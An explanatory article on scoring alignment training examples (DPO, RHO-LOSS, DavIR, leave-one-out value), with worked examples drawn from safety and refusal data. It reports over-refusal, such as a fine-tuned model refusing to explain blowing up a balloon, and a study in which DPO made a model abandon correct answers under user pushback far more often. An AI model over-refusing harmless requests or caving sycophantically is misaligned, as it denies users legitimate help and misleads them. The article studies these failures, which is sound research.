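# Estimating which alignment examples a model can learn, should learn and has not yet learned

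## What it means for a training example to be worth learning

Developers first pretrain a chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want, including useful answers to ordinary questions and refusals of dangerous requests. Alignment training is the part of fine-tuning that aims to make a model helpful and safe.

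Some of these examples improve the model a good deal, many hardly change it, and a few make it worse. Several research groups have proposed scores that estimate, before or during training, how much a given example will help. With a reliable score, a developer could drop examples that don't help, find mislabelled ones and decide what to collect next. The datasets are too large for anyone to do this by hand. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of language models whose developers released all their training data, and lists 2,152,112 prompts with a single response and 259,922 prompts with a pair of responses for just one chat model. Three safety collections supply about 5% of the single responses and 10% of the pairs.

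### Demonstrations and loss

The simplest training example is a demonstration, which pairs a prompt $x$ with one response $y$ for the model to imitate. The model assigns a probability to each token of the response, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, so it is 0.02 for a response with probability 0.98 and 13.8 for a response with probability one in a million. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss on the demonstrations.

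### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected, so unlike a demonstration it includes an example of what to avoid. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which the model writes two answers to a prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. Developers now often do without the labeller. For about half of its pairs, the Olmo 3 team took every preferred response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and every rejected response from a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the large model answers better.

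Older methods first trained a separate reward model on the pairs and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly. For one pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,(g_w - g_l)$$

where $g_w$ is the preferred response's gain in log-probability since training began,

$$g_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

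and $g_l$ is the same difference for the rejected response.

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive number $\beta$ sets how closely training holds the model to the reference policy. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller shift in the probabilities is enough to lower the loss. The implicit reward margin, $m$, measures how much more the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one than it did when training began.

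In an invented example, the prompt is "How do I kill a frozen program on my laptop?", the preferred response gives instructions, and the rejected response is a one-line refusal. The reference policy assigns the instructions a log-probability of −40 and the refusal −12. After some training, these become −35 and −14. The instructions have gained 5 and the refusal has lost 2, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.1 × (5 + 2) = 0.7. The loss is −log σ(0.7), about 0.40, down from 0.69 at the start, when the margin was zero. The refusal is still far more probable than these particular instructions, partly because a short text has fewer token probabilities to multiply. A positive margin means that the model has changed in the right direction, but it may still refuse.

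Rafailov and colleagues also showed that a training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to σ(−margin). In the example, this factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.33. It would be 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.95 at −3. DPO therefore has a crude built-in scoring rule, in which pairs lose weight as the model learns to order them correctly. A pair that the model orders wrongly keeps nearly its full weight, even if the label is wrong.

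### What safety examples look like

The typical safety demonstration is a harmful request followed by a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides the refusal into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale based on the request's illegality or danger. In a preference pair for the same request, the refusal is preferred and a compliant answer is rejected.

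Training a model on refusals tends to make it refuse harmless requests too. One Llama model that Kim and Kim fine-tuned on ordinary refusals would not explain how to blow up a balloon. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to cues in the wording of harmful training prompts. The model learns to refuse when a cue appears, and many of the cues are harmless in themselves.

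Safety data therefore also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with proper answers. The best-known catalogue of such requests is a test set, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It contains 250 prompts of ten types, including homonyms ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), violent verbs with harmless targets ("What's the best way to gut a fish?"), violence inside video games, definitions of alarming words, historical events, and private details of fictional characters. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Researchers have since applied the idea to training sets. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) generates prompts of 18 types, including satire, political metaphor and professional contexts.

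Borderline requests are harder to label, because the same information could serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes 200 pairs of short prompts, each matching a harmful prompt with a harmless one that has the same topic and sensitive keywords. Some of the harmless prompts are dual-use, and the over-refusal rate on them is about 18–20%. The set excludes prompts with an openly protective purpose ("Explain security measures to prevent..."), because models almost never refuse those.

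### Three separate questions

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) argued in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* that models should train on examples that are learnable, worth learning and not yet learnt. They worked mostly with image classifiers, but the distinctions also apply to prompts and responses. They judge examples using a holdout set, which is a set of examples kept out of training that represents what the model should do well on.

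An example is learnable if other data could help a model predict it, and noise otherwise. Suppose an annotator accidentally pastes a refusal to discuss poisons as the response to "How do I reset my router?" A good model gives that response a probability of one in a million, and no amount of good data about routers or poisons will make it more likely. A developer who picks the examples with the highest loss, thinking they have the most to teach the model, will pick this one early. Mindermann and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of selection on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, after giving 10% of the images random labels. Training on the highest-loss images reached 28% accuracy, compared with 85% for training on images drawn at random.

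Whether an example is worth learning depends on its effect on the holdout set. A clean example may concern something that rarely comes up, or may teach an unintended lesson. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, report a case of unintended learning from Olmo 3's preference data. They asked models factual questions that the models answered correctly, then pushed back with remarks such as "That's wrong!" and counted how often the models switched to a wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter model switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it. Yet only 11 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs contained a user correcting a fact, and none of those 11 showed the model giving in to the user.

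The cause was which models wrote the responses. Qwen3 32B gives way to pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and the student model learned this difference from pairs about other things. When Blank and colleagues trained only on pairs from these two models, the rate was 35%. When they swapped the preferred and rejected labels, it fell to 0.6%. A reader checking the pairs one at a time would have found nothing wrong with any of them, and a holdout set without pushback would not have revealed the problem either. This is why the choice of holdout set matters so much for alignment.

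An example is worth learning only if the model has not already learned it. Suppose a dataset contains ten thousand requests for bomb-making instructions, each followed by the same stock refusal, to which the model already gives a probability of 0.98. Every example is clean and concerns something important, but its loss is only about 0.02, and further training cannot reduce it by more than that. A developer who picks low-loss examples to avoid noise will fill the training run with these refusals and rank the laptop question, which the model still gets wrong, at the bottom. Curriculum learning, the practice of starting with easy examples, has this weakness because it has no way to skip what the model has already learned, as Mindermann and colleagues point out.

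One can check what a model has already learned without computing a loss, by sampling its answers. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this for harmless requests written to look like attacks, with role-play or hypothetical framings. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time. The researchers sampled four answers per prompt and kept the prompt if at least one answer complied, which left 91% of the prompts. If the model had been equally likely to refuse every prompt, nearly all of them would have been kept, but it refused 9% of them all four times. The model had not learned to answer those prompts, and the procedure discards them because it takes its training responses from the model's own compliant answers. *Safety for Whom?* applies a similar filter, dropping prompts for which the target model produced no verified compliant response.

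### Value as the change an example makes

All three properties bear on one quantity. Let $D$ be the training set and $V(D)$ the score, on some chosen measure, of a model trained on it, with higher scores better. The leave-one-out value of example $i$ is

$$V(D) - V(D \setminus \{i\})$$

that is, the score with the example in the training set minus the score without it. If a model answers 71.0% of harmless look-alike requests when the example is present and 70.8% when it is absent, the example is worth 0.2 percentage points. A mislabelled example will often have a negative value. One that the model has already learned from other data will have a value near zero, and so will one that has nothing to do with the measure; the number alone does not tell them apart.

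*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, traces the idea of valuing an example by retraining without it to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg in 1982. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) calls this "the most direct and conceptually faithful approach" to valuing data. The survey subtracts so that a helpful example scores above zero, but the later paper subtracts in the opposite order, so readers should check the signs when comparing papers.

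The value of a training example depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019, *What is your data worth?*). All three dependencies occur in alignment data.

Whether an example is worth learning depends most clearly on the measure used. Kim and Kim fine-tuned the same Llama-3.1-8B base model on two versions of 256 safety examples, one with the full refusals and one with the stock statements removed, leaving only the rationales. The two models did almost equally well on two sets of harmful requests, complying between 2% and 6% of the time. On the harmless prompts of XSTest, the model trained on full refusals complied 39% of the time and the model trained on rationales 71%. The value of Olmo 3's preference data also depends on the measure. The DPO stage that made the 7-billion-parameter model cave in more often also raised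 its score on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, from 65.1 to 79.6.

An example's value also depends on the model and the training method. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a preference pair that benefits one model may harm another. The paper infers this from estimated values and from how little the best pairs for one model family overlap with those for another, without retraining a model for each pair. *Olmo 3* provides direct evidence for whole datasets. When the developers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model further on Qwen3 32B's responses as demonstrations, its benchmark average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used responses from Qwen3 32B as the preferred responses in preference pairs, the average rose to 72.9. They guess that the model had already seen better demonstrations,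 so it could still learn only from the contrast with a worse response.

An example's value depends on the rest of the training data, and duplication is the simplest case. If a training set has two identical copies of its only example about frozen programs, removing either copy changes almost nothing, so each has a leave-one-out value near zero. But if both are removed, the model may not learn the lesson.

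Computing these values directly takes $n+1$ training runs for $n$ examples: one on the full set and one with each example left out. The DPO stage for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model drew on a pool of 200,000 pairs, and a sweep over learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job. If a single job took the full 18 hours, 200,001 jobs would take more than 25 years on the project's cluster of 1,024 GPUs. At the developers' price of 2 dollars per GPU-hour, they would cost about 460 million dollars, compared with 2.75 million for training the model itself.

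Even spending that money might not produce a usable answer. Removing one pair in 200,000 shifts a benchmark score very little, and *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) notes that many examples may appear to have negligible value under leave-one-out. Scores also vary between repeated evaluations, enough that the Olmo 3 developers averaged three for their 7-billion-parameter models. Separating a tiny real effect from this variation would require repeating each of the 200,001 runs several times. Practical methods estimate the effect instead. Reducible holdout loss compares two models' losses on the example, and influence functions use gradients. Data Shapley values average the example's contribution over many possible training sets, which deals with the duplicates but makes the exact calculation even longer.

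## Reducible holdout loss: the original method

Reducible holdout loss (RHO-LOSS) estimates how much an example would improve a model without training on that example first. Mindermann and colleagues designed it to shorten training on large collections of web data, which can take months. Adding machines speeds up training, but the gains shrink as each training step is split among more of them. Web data is also so plentiful that training often ends before the model has seen all of it once, so it makes sense to leave out the least useful examples.

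The method builds on online batch selection. In ordinary training, the computer draws a small random batch of examples, calculates the loss on them and adjusts the model's parameters. With online batch selection, it draws a larger batch, scores every example in it and trains only on those with the highest scores. Older versions scored each example by its loss or by the size of its gradient, which measures how strongly the example would change the parameters. Both scores select examples that are hard for the current model. Mindermann and colleagues wanted to select the examples that would most lower the loss on a holdout set.

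### Deriving the score

Let $D_t$ be the data that the model has trained on so far, and let the holdout set $H$ consist of prompts $x_H$ and responses $y_H$. Write $p(y \mid x; D)$ for the probability that a model trained on $D$ assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$, and $L(y \mid x; D)$ for the loss, $-\log p(y \mid x; D)$. For an image classifier, $x$ is an image and $y$ its label. The best next example $(x, y)$ is the one that maximises

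$$\log p(y_H \mid x_H; D_t, (x,y))$$

or, equivalently, minimises the holdout loss after training on it. Calculating this directly would mean training a separate copy of the model on each candidate and running every copy on the whole holdout set, at every step.

The derivation finds a shortcut by treating training as Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the parameters, revises these probabilities as data arrive, and predicts by averaging over all the settings. For such a learner, Bayes' rule makes it possible to swap the roles of the candidate's response and the holdout responses:

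$$p(y_H \mid x_H; D_t, (x,y)) = \frac{p(y \mid x; D_t, H)\; p(y_H \mid x_H, x; D_t)}{p(y \mid x, x_H; D_t)}$$

Two of these terms contain a prompt without its response. In $p(y_H \mid x_H, x; D_t)$, for instance, the learner has seen the candidate's prompt $x$ but not $y$. A prompt alone cannot update the model, as Deng, Cui and Zhu explain in *Towards Accelerated Model Training via Bayesian Data Selection* (2023), so $x$ can go. For the same reason, $x_H$ can go from the denominator. This is the assumption of conditional independence. Taking logarithms then gives

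$$\log p(y_H \mid x_H; D_t, (x,y)) = \log p(y_H \mid x_H; D_t) + L(y \mid x; D_t) - L(y \mid x; D_t, H)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking. The remaining terms are the current model's loss on the candidate minus the loss, on the same candidate, of a model that has also trained on the holdout set.

Mindermann and colleagues derived the same formula differently in a 2021 workshop paper, where they called the method Goldilocks Selection. They started from the fact that information is symmetric, so the candidate provides exactly as much information about the holdout responses as the holdout set provides about the candidate's response. The second quantity takes much less computation.

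Suppose a learner considers two rules equally likely. The first says an assistant should explain how to kill a computer program, and the second says it should refuse any request containing the word "kill". The candidate is the question about a frozen program, answered with instructions. That answer has probability 0.9 under the first rule and 0.3 under the second, so the learner predicts it with probability 0.6. The holdout set contains one similar example, whose answer has probability 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second, so the learner predicts it with probability 0.5.

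If the learner trains on the candidate, its belief in the first rule rises to 0.75, and its prediction for the holdout example rises from 0.5 to 0.65. If it trains on the holdout example instead, its belief in the first rule rises to 0.8, and its prediction for the candidate rises from 0.6 to 0.78. In each case the prediction grows by a factor of 1.3, so the loss falls by log 1.3, or about 0.26.

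The formula still requires a model trained on $D_t$ and $H$ together, and this model would need updating after every step. Mindermann and colleagues replaced it with a holdout model, trained once on the holdout set alone. This gives the reducible holdout loss:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = L(y \mid x; D_t) - L(y \mid x; H)$$

The term $L(y \mid x; H)$ is the irreducible loss. With a very large holdout set, it would be the lowest loss the model could reach on the example without training on it.

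### Four examples

The table applies the score to four training examples, with invented losses per token.

| Training example | Current model's loss | Holdout model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned: a request for bomb-making instructions, with the usual stock refusal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Mislabelled: the question about resetting a router, with a refusal pasted in by accident | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
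| Unusual: a beekeeper's question about storing a toxic chemical, answered well | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Useful: the question about killing a frozen program, answered with instructions | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Ranking by the current model's loss would put the mislabelled router question first, and ranking by low holdout loss would put the familiar refusal first. Ranking by the current model's loss minus the holdout loss puts the frozen program question first. The current model still does badly on that question but the holdout model does well, so other data evidently contain what is needed to answer it.

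The beekeeper's question scores almost as low as the router question, although its answer is correct. The holdout model predicts that answer poorly only because the holdout set contains little about toxic chemicals with legitimate uses. If the developer added a few dozen questions about such chemicals to the holdout set, the holdout model's loss might fall from 2.2 to 0.6. The score would then be 1.9, the highest of the four.

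Mindermann and colleagues regard a low score for unusual examples as correct. They assume that the holdout set comes from the same source as the data the model will be used on, so an example unlike anything in the holdout set should rarely matter. A developer who picks the holdout set for convenience cannot rely on that assumption.

### The algorithm

In most of the experiments, training proceeds as follows:

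1. Train a holdout model on the holdout set, keeping the version with the lowest validation loss.
2. Run this model once over the training set and store its loss on each example.
3. Draw 320 training examples at random and calculate the current model's loss on each.
4. Subtract the stored losses, and train on the 32 examples with the highest scores.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new examples until the training set runs out, then reshuffle and start again.

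The stored losses are fixed, so an example's score changes only when the current model's loss on it changes. A high score falls once the model has learned the example, and can rise again in a later pass if the model forgets it.

The algorithm picks 32 examples at once but scores each one separately, so two near-identical examples can both score highly when either one would be enough. Mindermann and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a single training step barely changes the model and therefore the other scores. They also selected a tenth of the examples without tuning that fraction. When they tried other fractions on three datasets, some worked better on two of them.

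Scoring takes extra computation. Calculating a loss requires only a forward pass through the model, while training also requires a backward pass to find the gradient, so training on an example takes about three times as much computation as scoring it. Scoring 320 examples therefore takes about 3.3 times as much computation as training on 32. Extra machines can do the scoring in parallel. Mindermann and colleagues had this arrangement in mind, so they mostly measured speed in epochs, or passes through the data, rather than in total computation. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) later pretrained language models with equal computing budgets and found no benefit from the method.

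### What the approximations cost

The derivation describes a Bayesian learner that updates its holdout model during training. The algorithm instead trains ordinary neural networks by gradient descent, keeps the holdout model fixed, and can use a holdout model much smaller than the main model. Mindermann and colleagues tested how much each change alters the ranking of examples.

They used QMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because the near-exact method takes too much computation on harder tasks. They gave 10% of the images random labels and duplicated some of the data to imitate web data. Their near-exact score came from ensembles of five networks, trained to convergence after every batch. They then reduced the computation one change at a time and calculated the rank correlation between each resulting score and the near-exact one. The correlation is 1 if two scores put the examples in the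 same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Change, added to those above it | Rank correlation with the near-exact score |
|---|---|
| A single network replaces the ensemble of five | 0.75 |
| Each batch gets one gradient step, without training to convergence | 0.76 |
| The holdout model stays fixed during training | 0.63 |
| The holdout model has 256 hidden units per layer, down from 512 | 0.51 |

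Some of the disagreement would arise even if the scoring rules were equally good, because each version of the method picks different examples and the models and their losses diverge during training. On the other hand, these figures come from one easy dataset and cover only the first pass through it.

A correlation of 0.51 is low for a measurement but can be enough for choosing a tenth of the data. If both scores followed a bell curve, about a third of the examples in the top tenth by the approximate score would also be in the top tenth by the near-exact score, compared with a tenth by chance. The average near-exact score of the chosen examples would exceed that of a random choice by about half as much as the best possible choice would. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, so these figures are rough. Swapping two useful examples in the ranking also does little harm, as long as mislabelled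 and already learned examples stay near the bottom.

Even a weak holdout model gives mislabelled examples a high irreducible loss, because random labels are unpredictable for small and large networks alike. In image experiments, Mindermann and colleagues replaced a ResNet-18 holdout model with one that had 21 times fewer parameters. The small model's accuracy was 7 to 11.5 percentage points below that of the main model, yet it sped up training at least as much as the large holdout model did. A small holdout model often has a higher loss than the model being trained, so some scores are negative. This doesn't affect the method, which uses only the ranking of the scores.

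One small holdout model also worked for seven different network designs and for a range of batch sizes and learning rates. Most of the exceptions were settings in which ordinary training also did very badly. A developer can therefore reuse one holdout model for many training runs instead of training a new one each time.

#### Leaving the holdout model fixed

Dropping $D_t$ from the second loss looks like the hardest approximation to defend. Mindermann and colleagues (2021) called it reasonable when the model has seen much less training data than the holdout set contains, or when the holdout model is too small to absorb the extra data. The first condition fails in a long training run.

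In practice, the fixed holdout model worked better. Mindermann and colleagues compared the two versions on CIFAR-10 after giving 20% of the images random labels. Training reached 88.6% accuracy with a fixed holdout model and 86.1% with one that they kept updating. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the updated version reached 75% accuracy in 24 epochs, while the fixed version took 30. But the updated version stalled at 88%, and the fixed version passed 90%.

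The original paper gives two reasons for not updating the holdout model on the selected data. First, if a mislabelled example is selected and both models train on it, both losses fall, but the difference between them may stay large, so the example is likely to be selected again in the next pass. If only the main model trains on it, that model's loss falls and the score falls too. Second, updating can make the holdout model worse, because the data are selected to suit the main model. When the main model has yet to learn some class of images, the algorithm picks many examples of that class, and a holdout model that already knows the class may get worse at others.

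Deng and colleagues still consider the approximations "less principled" and tried to improve on them by estimating the second loss from a mixture of the holdout model and the current model, averaging the current model's predictions over many plausible parameter settings. Using the same holdout model as RHO-LOSS, this version reached 52.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, in 52 epochs, compared with 77 for RHO-LOSS. The cruder approximation in RHO-LOSS therefore slowed training more than it lowered final accuracy, which was 61% compared with 63% for the new version.

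Other researchers have replaced the holdout model. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (Sujit, Nath and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the loss of an older copy of the network, which many reinforcement learning algorithms already keep. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt instead of training a separate model.

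### Results on seven datasets

Besides the digits, Mindermann and colleagues used four image datasets and two text datasets. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 contain small images of everyday objects and animals. Clothing-1M has over a million photographs of clothes from the web, labelled with 14 classes, and many of the labels are wrong. In the text tasks, the model classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical (CoLA) or as positive or negative in sentiment (SST-2). The table compares RHO-LOSS with training on randomly drawn examples.

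| Dataset | Target accuracy | Epochs to target, random | Epochs to target, RHO-LOSS | Final accuracy, random | Final accuracy, RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M | 69% | 30 | 2 | 70% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | never | 65 | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% random labels | 85% | never | 49 | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.5% | 133 | 77 | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% random labels | 47.5% | 116 | 65 | 50% | 60% |
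| CINIC-10 | 77.5% | 97 | 38 | 80% | 83% |
| CINIC-10, 10% random labels | 67.5% | 38 | 17 | 78% | 82% |
| SST-2 | 90% | 6 | 3 | 90% | 92% |
| CoLA | 80% | never | 39 | 76% | 80% |

The largest speed-up came on Clothing-1M, the dataset most like the web data the method was intended for. Across five network designs, training needed 18 times fewer steps on average. For the design in the table, total computation, including the holdout model's, fell by a factor of 2.7. The holdout model had trained on only a tenth of the images and was 62% accurate, well below the accuracy of the models it helped to train.

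The holdout images for Clothing-1M were also part of the training set, so the holdout model had been trained on a tenth of the examples it scored. Its loss could have been too low on some of those with wrong labels. Brief training probably limited this effect, since networks take time to memorise wrong labels.

The results on Clothing-1M also show why the score needs both losses. Selecting the images with the highest current loss gave a final accuracy of 65%, below random selection. Selecting those with the lowest irreducible loss gave only 48%. That rule avoids wrong labels but, like curriculum learning, it cannot skip images the model has already learned. It also failed on the cleaner datasets, reaching 60% on CIFAR-10 compared with 87% for random selection.

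The comparison on the CIFAR datasets and the text tasks gives RHO-LOSS an unfair advantage, because all the methods trained on half of the available data but only RHO-LOSS also used the other half, to train its holdout model. Mindermann and colleagues also ran a version without extra data, in which they split the training set in two, trained a small holdout model on each half and used it to score the other half. Training was still faster, reaching 90% on CIFAR-10 in 47 epochs compared with 177. The advantage in final accuracy shrank from 4 percentage points to 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and from 7 points to 0.3 on CIFAR-100. The evidence that selecting examples by this score speeds up training is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves the final model.

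#### Wrong labels

The experiments with random labels test whether the score can separate hard examples from mislabelled ones. RHO-LOSS picked fewer mislabelled images than random selection did, even with a small holdout model, while selection by loss or gradient size picked far more. On CIFAR-10, RHO-LOSS reached 91% accuracy with or without the random labels. Selection by highest loss reached 90% without them, but its accuracy collapsed with them.

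Human labelling errors are rarely random, so Mindermann and colleagues also tested more realistic errors on handwritten digits. They swapped the labels of digits that are easy to confuse, for example relabelling half of all 2s as 5s. In another test they used digits so badly formed that more than one label was plausible. RHO-LOSS still sped up training in both tests, while the methods based on loss and gradient size did worse.

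The method can detect a systematic error only if the holdout set is free of it. If annotators refused the same harmless requests in both the training and holdout sets, the holdout model would learn to predict those refusals. The refusals would then have a low irreducible loss, and any that the current model had not yet learned would score highly.

None of these experiments required the model to write text. In the two language tasks, the model chose between two labels, so each example had a single short answer. A chatbot's response can run to hundreds of tokens, and many different responses may be equally good.

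### Rare classes

Mindermann and colleagues also tested what happens to uncommon examples. They kept all the images from 20 randomly chosen classes of CIFAR-100 but only 6% of the images from the other 80, so the 20 classes made up 80% of the data.

Selection by loss or gradient size picked more images from the rare classes than random selection did, while RHO-LOSS picked somewhat fewer. The holdout set contained few images from these classes, so the holdout model had a higher loss on them, which lowered their scores. The beekeeper's question in the earlier table gets a lower score for the same reason.

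That is the right outcome for this experiment, since the rare classes contributed little to test accuracy. It would be wrong where rare mistakes are serious, as they can be with safety data. Mindermann and colleagues raised a similar concern about minority groups. They warned that the method could favour rare groups, because models learn majority groups sooner and the loss on rare ones stays high for longer. It could also neglect them, because they affect the holdout loss less. They suggested training the holdout model on unbiased data, which would mean treating all groups as equally important to learn.

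Later experiments showed both effects. Deng and colleagues trained models on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, then tested them on equal numbers from each class. RHO-LOSS reached 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for random selection, so it helped on average even when every class counted equally. Their own method, which replaced the holdout model with a large pretrained image model, reached 68%. They attribute part of the gap to the holdout set, which was as unbalanced as the training set and so produced a biased holdout model.

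Average accuracy can hide a class on which the model does very badly, so *REDUCR* (Bankes, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2023) measured accuracy on the worst class. On five of six datasets, RHO-LOSS raised it by 2 to 5 percentage points compared with random selection. On the sixth, Clothing-1M, where the method had its most impressive speed-up, average accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.1% but accuracy on the worst class fell from 39.2% to 27.8%. The result varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

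Like Mindermann and colleagues in their warning, Bankes and colleagues explain that examples from an uncommon class may get low scores because the class has little effect on the total holdout loss. They train a separate holdout model for each class, with extra weight on that class's examples, and add up the resulting scores. During training, the sum gives more weight to the classes on which the main model does worst. On Clothing-1M, this raised worst-class accuracy to 53.9% and average accuracy to 72.7%, both higher than with RHO-LOSS or random selection. The method needs more compute as the number of classes grows, and the developer must decide in advance which classes to protect.

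## Loss differences for language-model responses

Unlike a single label, a chatbot's response is a sequence of tokens, and its loss is the sum of the losses from predicting each token. The derivation of RHO-LOSS still works because it doesn't require $y$ to be short, but the losses become harder to compare.

The total loss grows with every token, so a long response has more loss for training to remove. Averaging the loss over tokens creates the opposite bias. The start of a response is usually the hardest part to predict, because a prompt leaves many ways to begin and each token narrows what can follow. Long responses therefore tend to have lower average losses. *DavIR* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this on everyday instructions, school mathematics problems and short programming tasks. With two small Gemma models, the rank correlation between length and average loss ranged from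 −0.68 to −0.85.

The loss also depends on wording. A model that would recommend a keyboard shortcut for closing a frozen program may give a low probability to a response that recommends the Task Manager, even though either would help. So a model with a high loss on one response may still answer well, and its loss may fall only because it has picked up the dataset's style.

### DavIR: dividing by the starting loss

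DavIR, which Zhou and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2025, is a loss-difference score that needs no holdout set. The developer fine-tunes a base model on the full dataset, computes the loss on each example before and after, and ranks the examples by

$$S(x,y) = \frac{L_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) - L_{\text{full}}(y \mid x)}{L_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{full}}(y \mid x)}{L_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

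where $L_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's loss and $L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss after fine-tuning on everything. The developer then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on the top-ranked examples. Zhou and colleagues call the fully fine-tuned model the reference model. It should not be confused with DPO's reference policy, which is the model before training.

*LoBaSS*, an early version of the paper (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), introduced the division to remove examples that are too hard, not to account for length. If the loss falls from 6.0 to 4.5, the difference is 1.5, but the model still predicts the response badly. A fall from 1.8 to 0.6 is a smaller difference, 1.2, but a better sign of learning. Dividing each difference by the starting loss gives scores of 0.25 and 0.67, which reverses the order.

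The invented example below shows how division changes the effect of length. The short response is a 10-token refusal, and the long one is a 100-token set of instructions. The base model's loss is 3 on each of the first 10 tokens and 1 on each later token. Fine-tuning lowers every token's loss by a fifth.

| | Refusal, 10 tokens | Instructions, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss, base model | 30 | 120 |
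| Total loss after fine-tuning | 24 | 96 |
| Difference in total loss | 6 | 24 |
| Difference in loss per token | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| DavIR score | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The model has made the same proportional progress on both responses. The difference in totals ranks the instructions higher, the difference per token ranks the refusal higher, and DavIR ranks them equally. DavIR gives the same result with totals or averages because the number of tokens cancels. In safety data, refusals are often much shorter than helpful answers, so a bias towards short responses could shift a dataset towards refusing.

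Zhou and colleagues found such a bias in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses written by OpenAI models. Without the division, the highest-scoring examples were very short. The next table gives the absolute value of the rank correlation between score and length. LIMA is a set of 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, GSM8K contains the mathematics problems, and MBPP contains the programming tasks.

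| Dataset | Gemma 2B, undivided | Gemma 2B, DavIR | Gemma 2 2B, undivided | Gemma 2 2B, DavIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| LIMA | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| MBPP | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

Division reduced the correlation in seven of the eight cases and raised it in the other. Division removes the bias completely only if fine-tuning lowers the loss by the same proportion throughout a response. If fine-tuning instead halves the loss on the first 10 tokens, where the model settles on a format, and leaves the loss on the rest unchanged, the refusal scores 0.5 and the instructions score 0.125.

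The highest-scoring examples that Zhou and colleagues list fit this pattern, since nearly all the responses are one short sentence. The top response is the single word "Telegram", which answers a question about which of three apps is the odd one out. Another is a stock statement that a GPT model cannot fulfil the instruction, in reply to a request for a 3D model of a house. Some of the responses are not good answers. For example, one instruction asks the model to turn an equation into an algebraic expression, and the response is another equation.

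### Results with a fraction of Alpaca

The paper's main result is that training on 6% of Alpaca, about 3,000 examples chosen by DavIR, produces a better model than training on the full dataset. For LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, both GPT-4 and a human annotator preferred the responses of the models trained on the smaller set. GPT-4 judged responses for 800 prompts, and the annotator judged responses for 100.

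The abstract extends this claim to the Gemma family, but the paper's figures for Gemma 2B contradict it. The figures are the percentages of answers that a language model judged better than GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, a test of 805 questions.

| Training data | 3,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 8,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 10.6 | 16.1 | 16.3 |
| Highest undivided difference | 9.9 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
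| Highest DavIR score | 10.8 | 20.2 | 20.4 |
| Full dataset (52,000 examples) | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |

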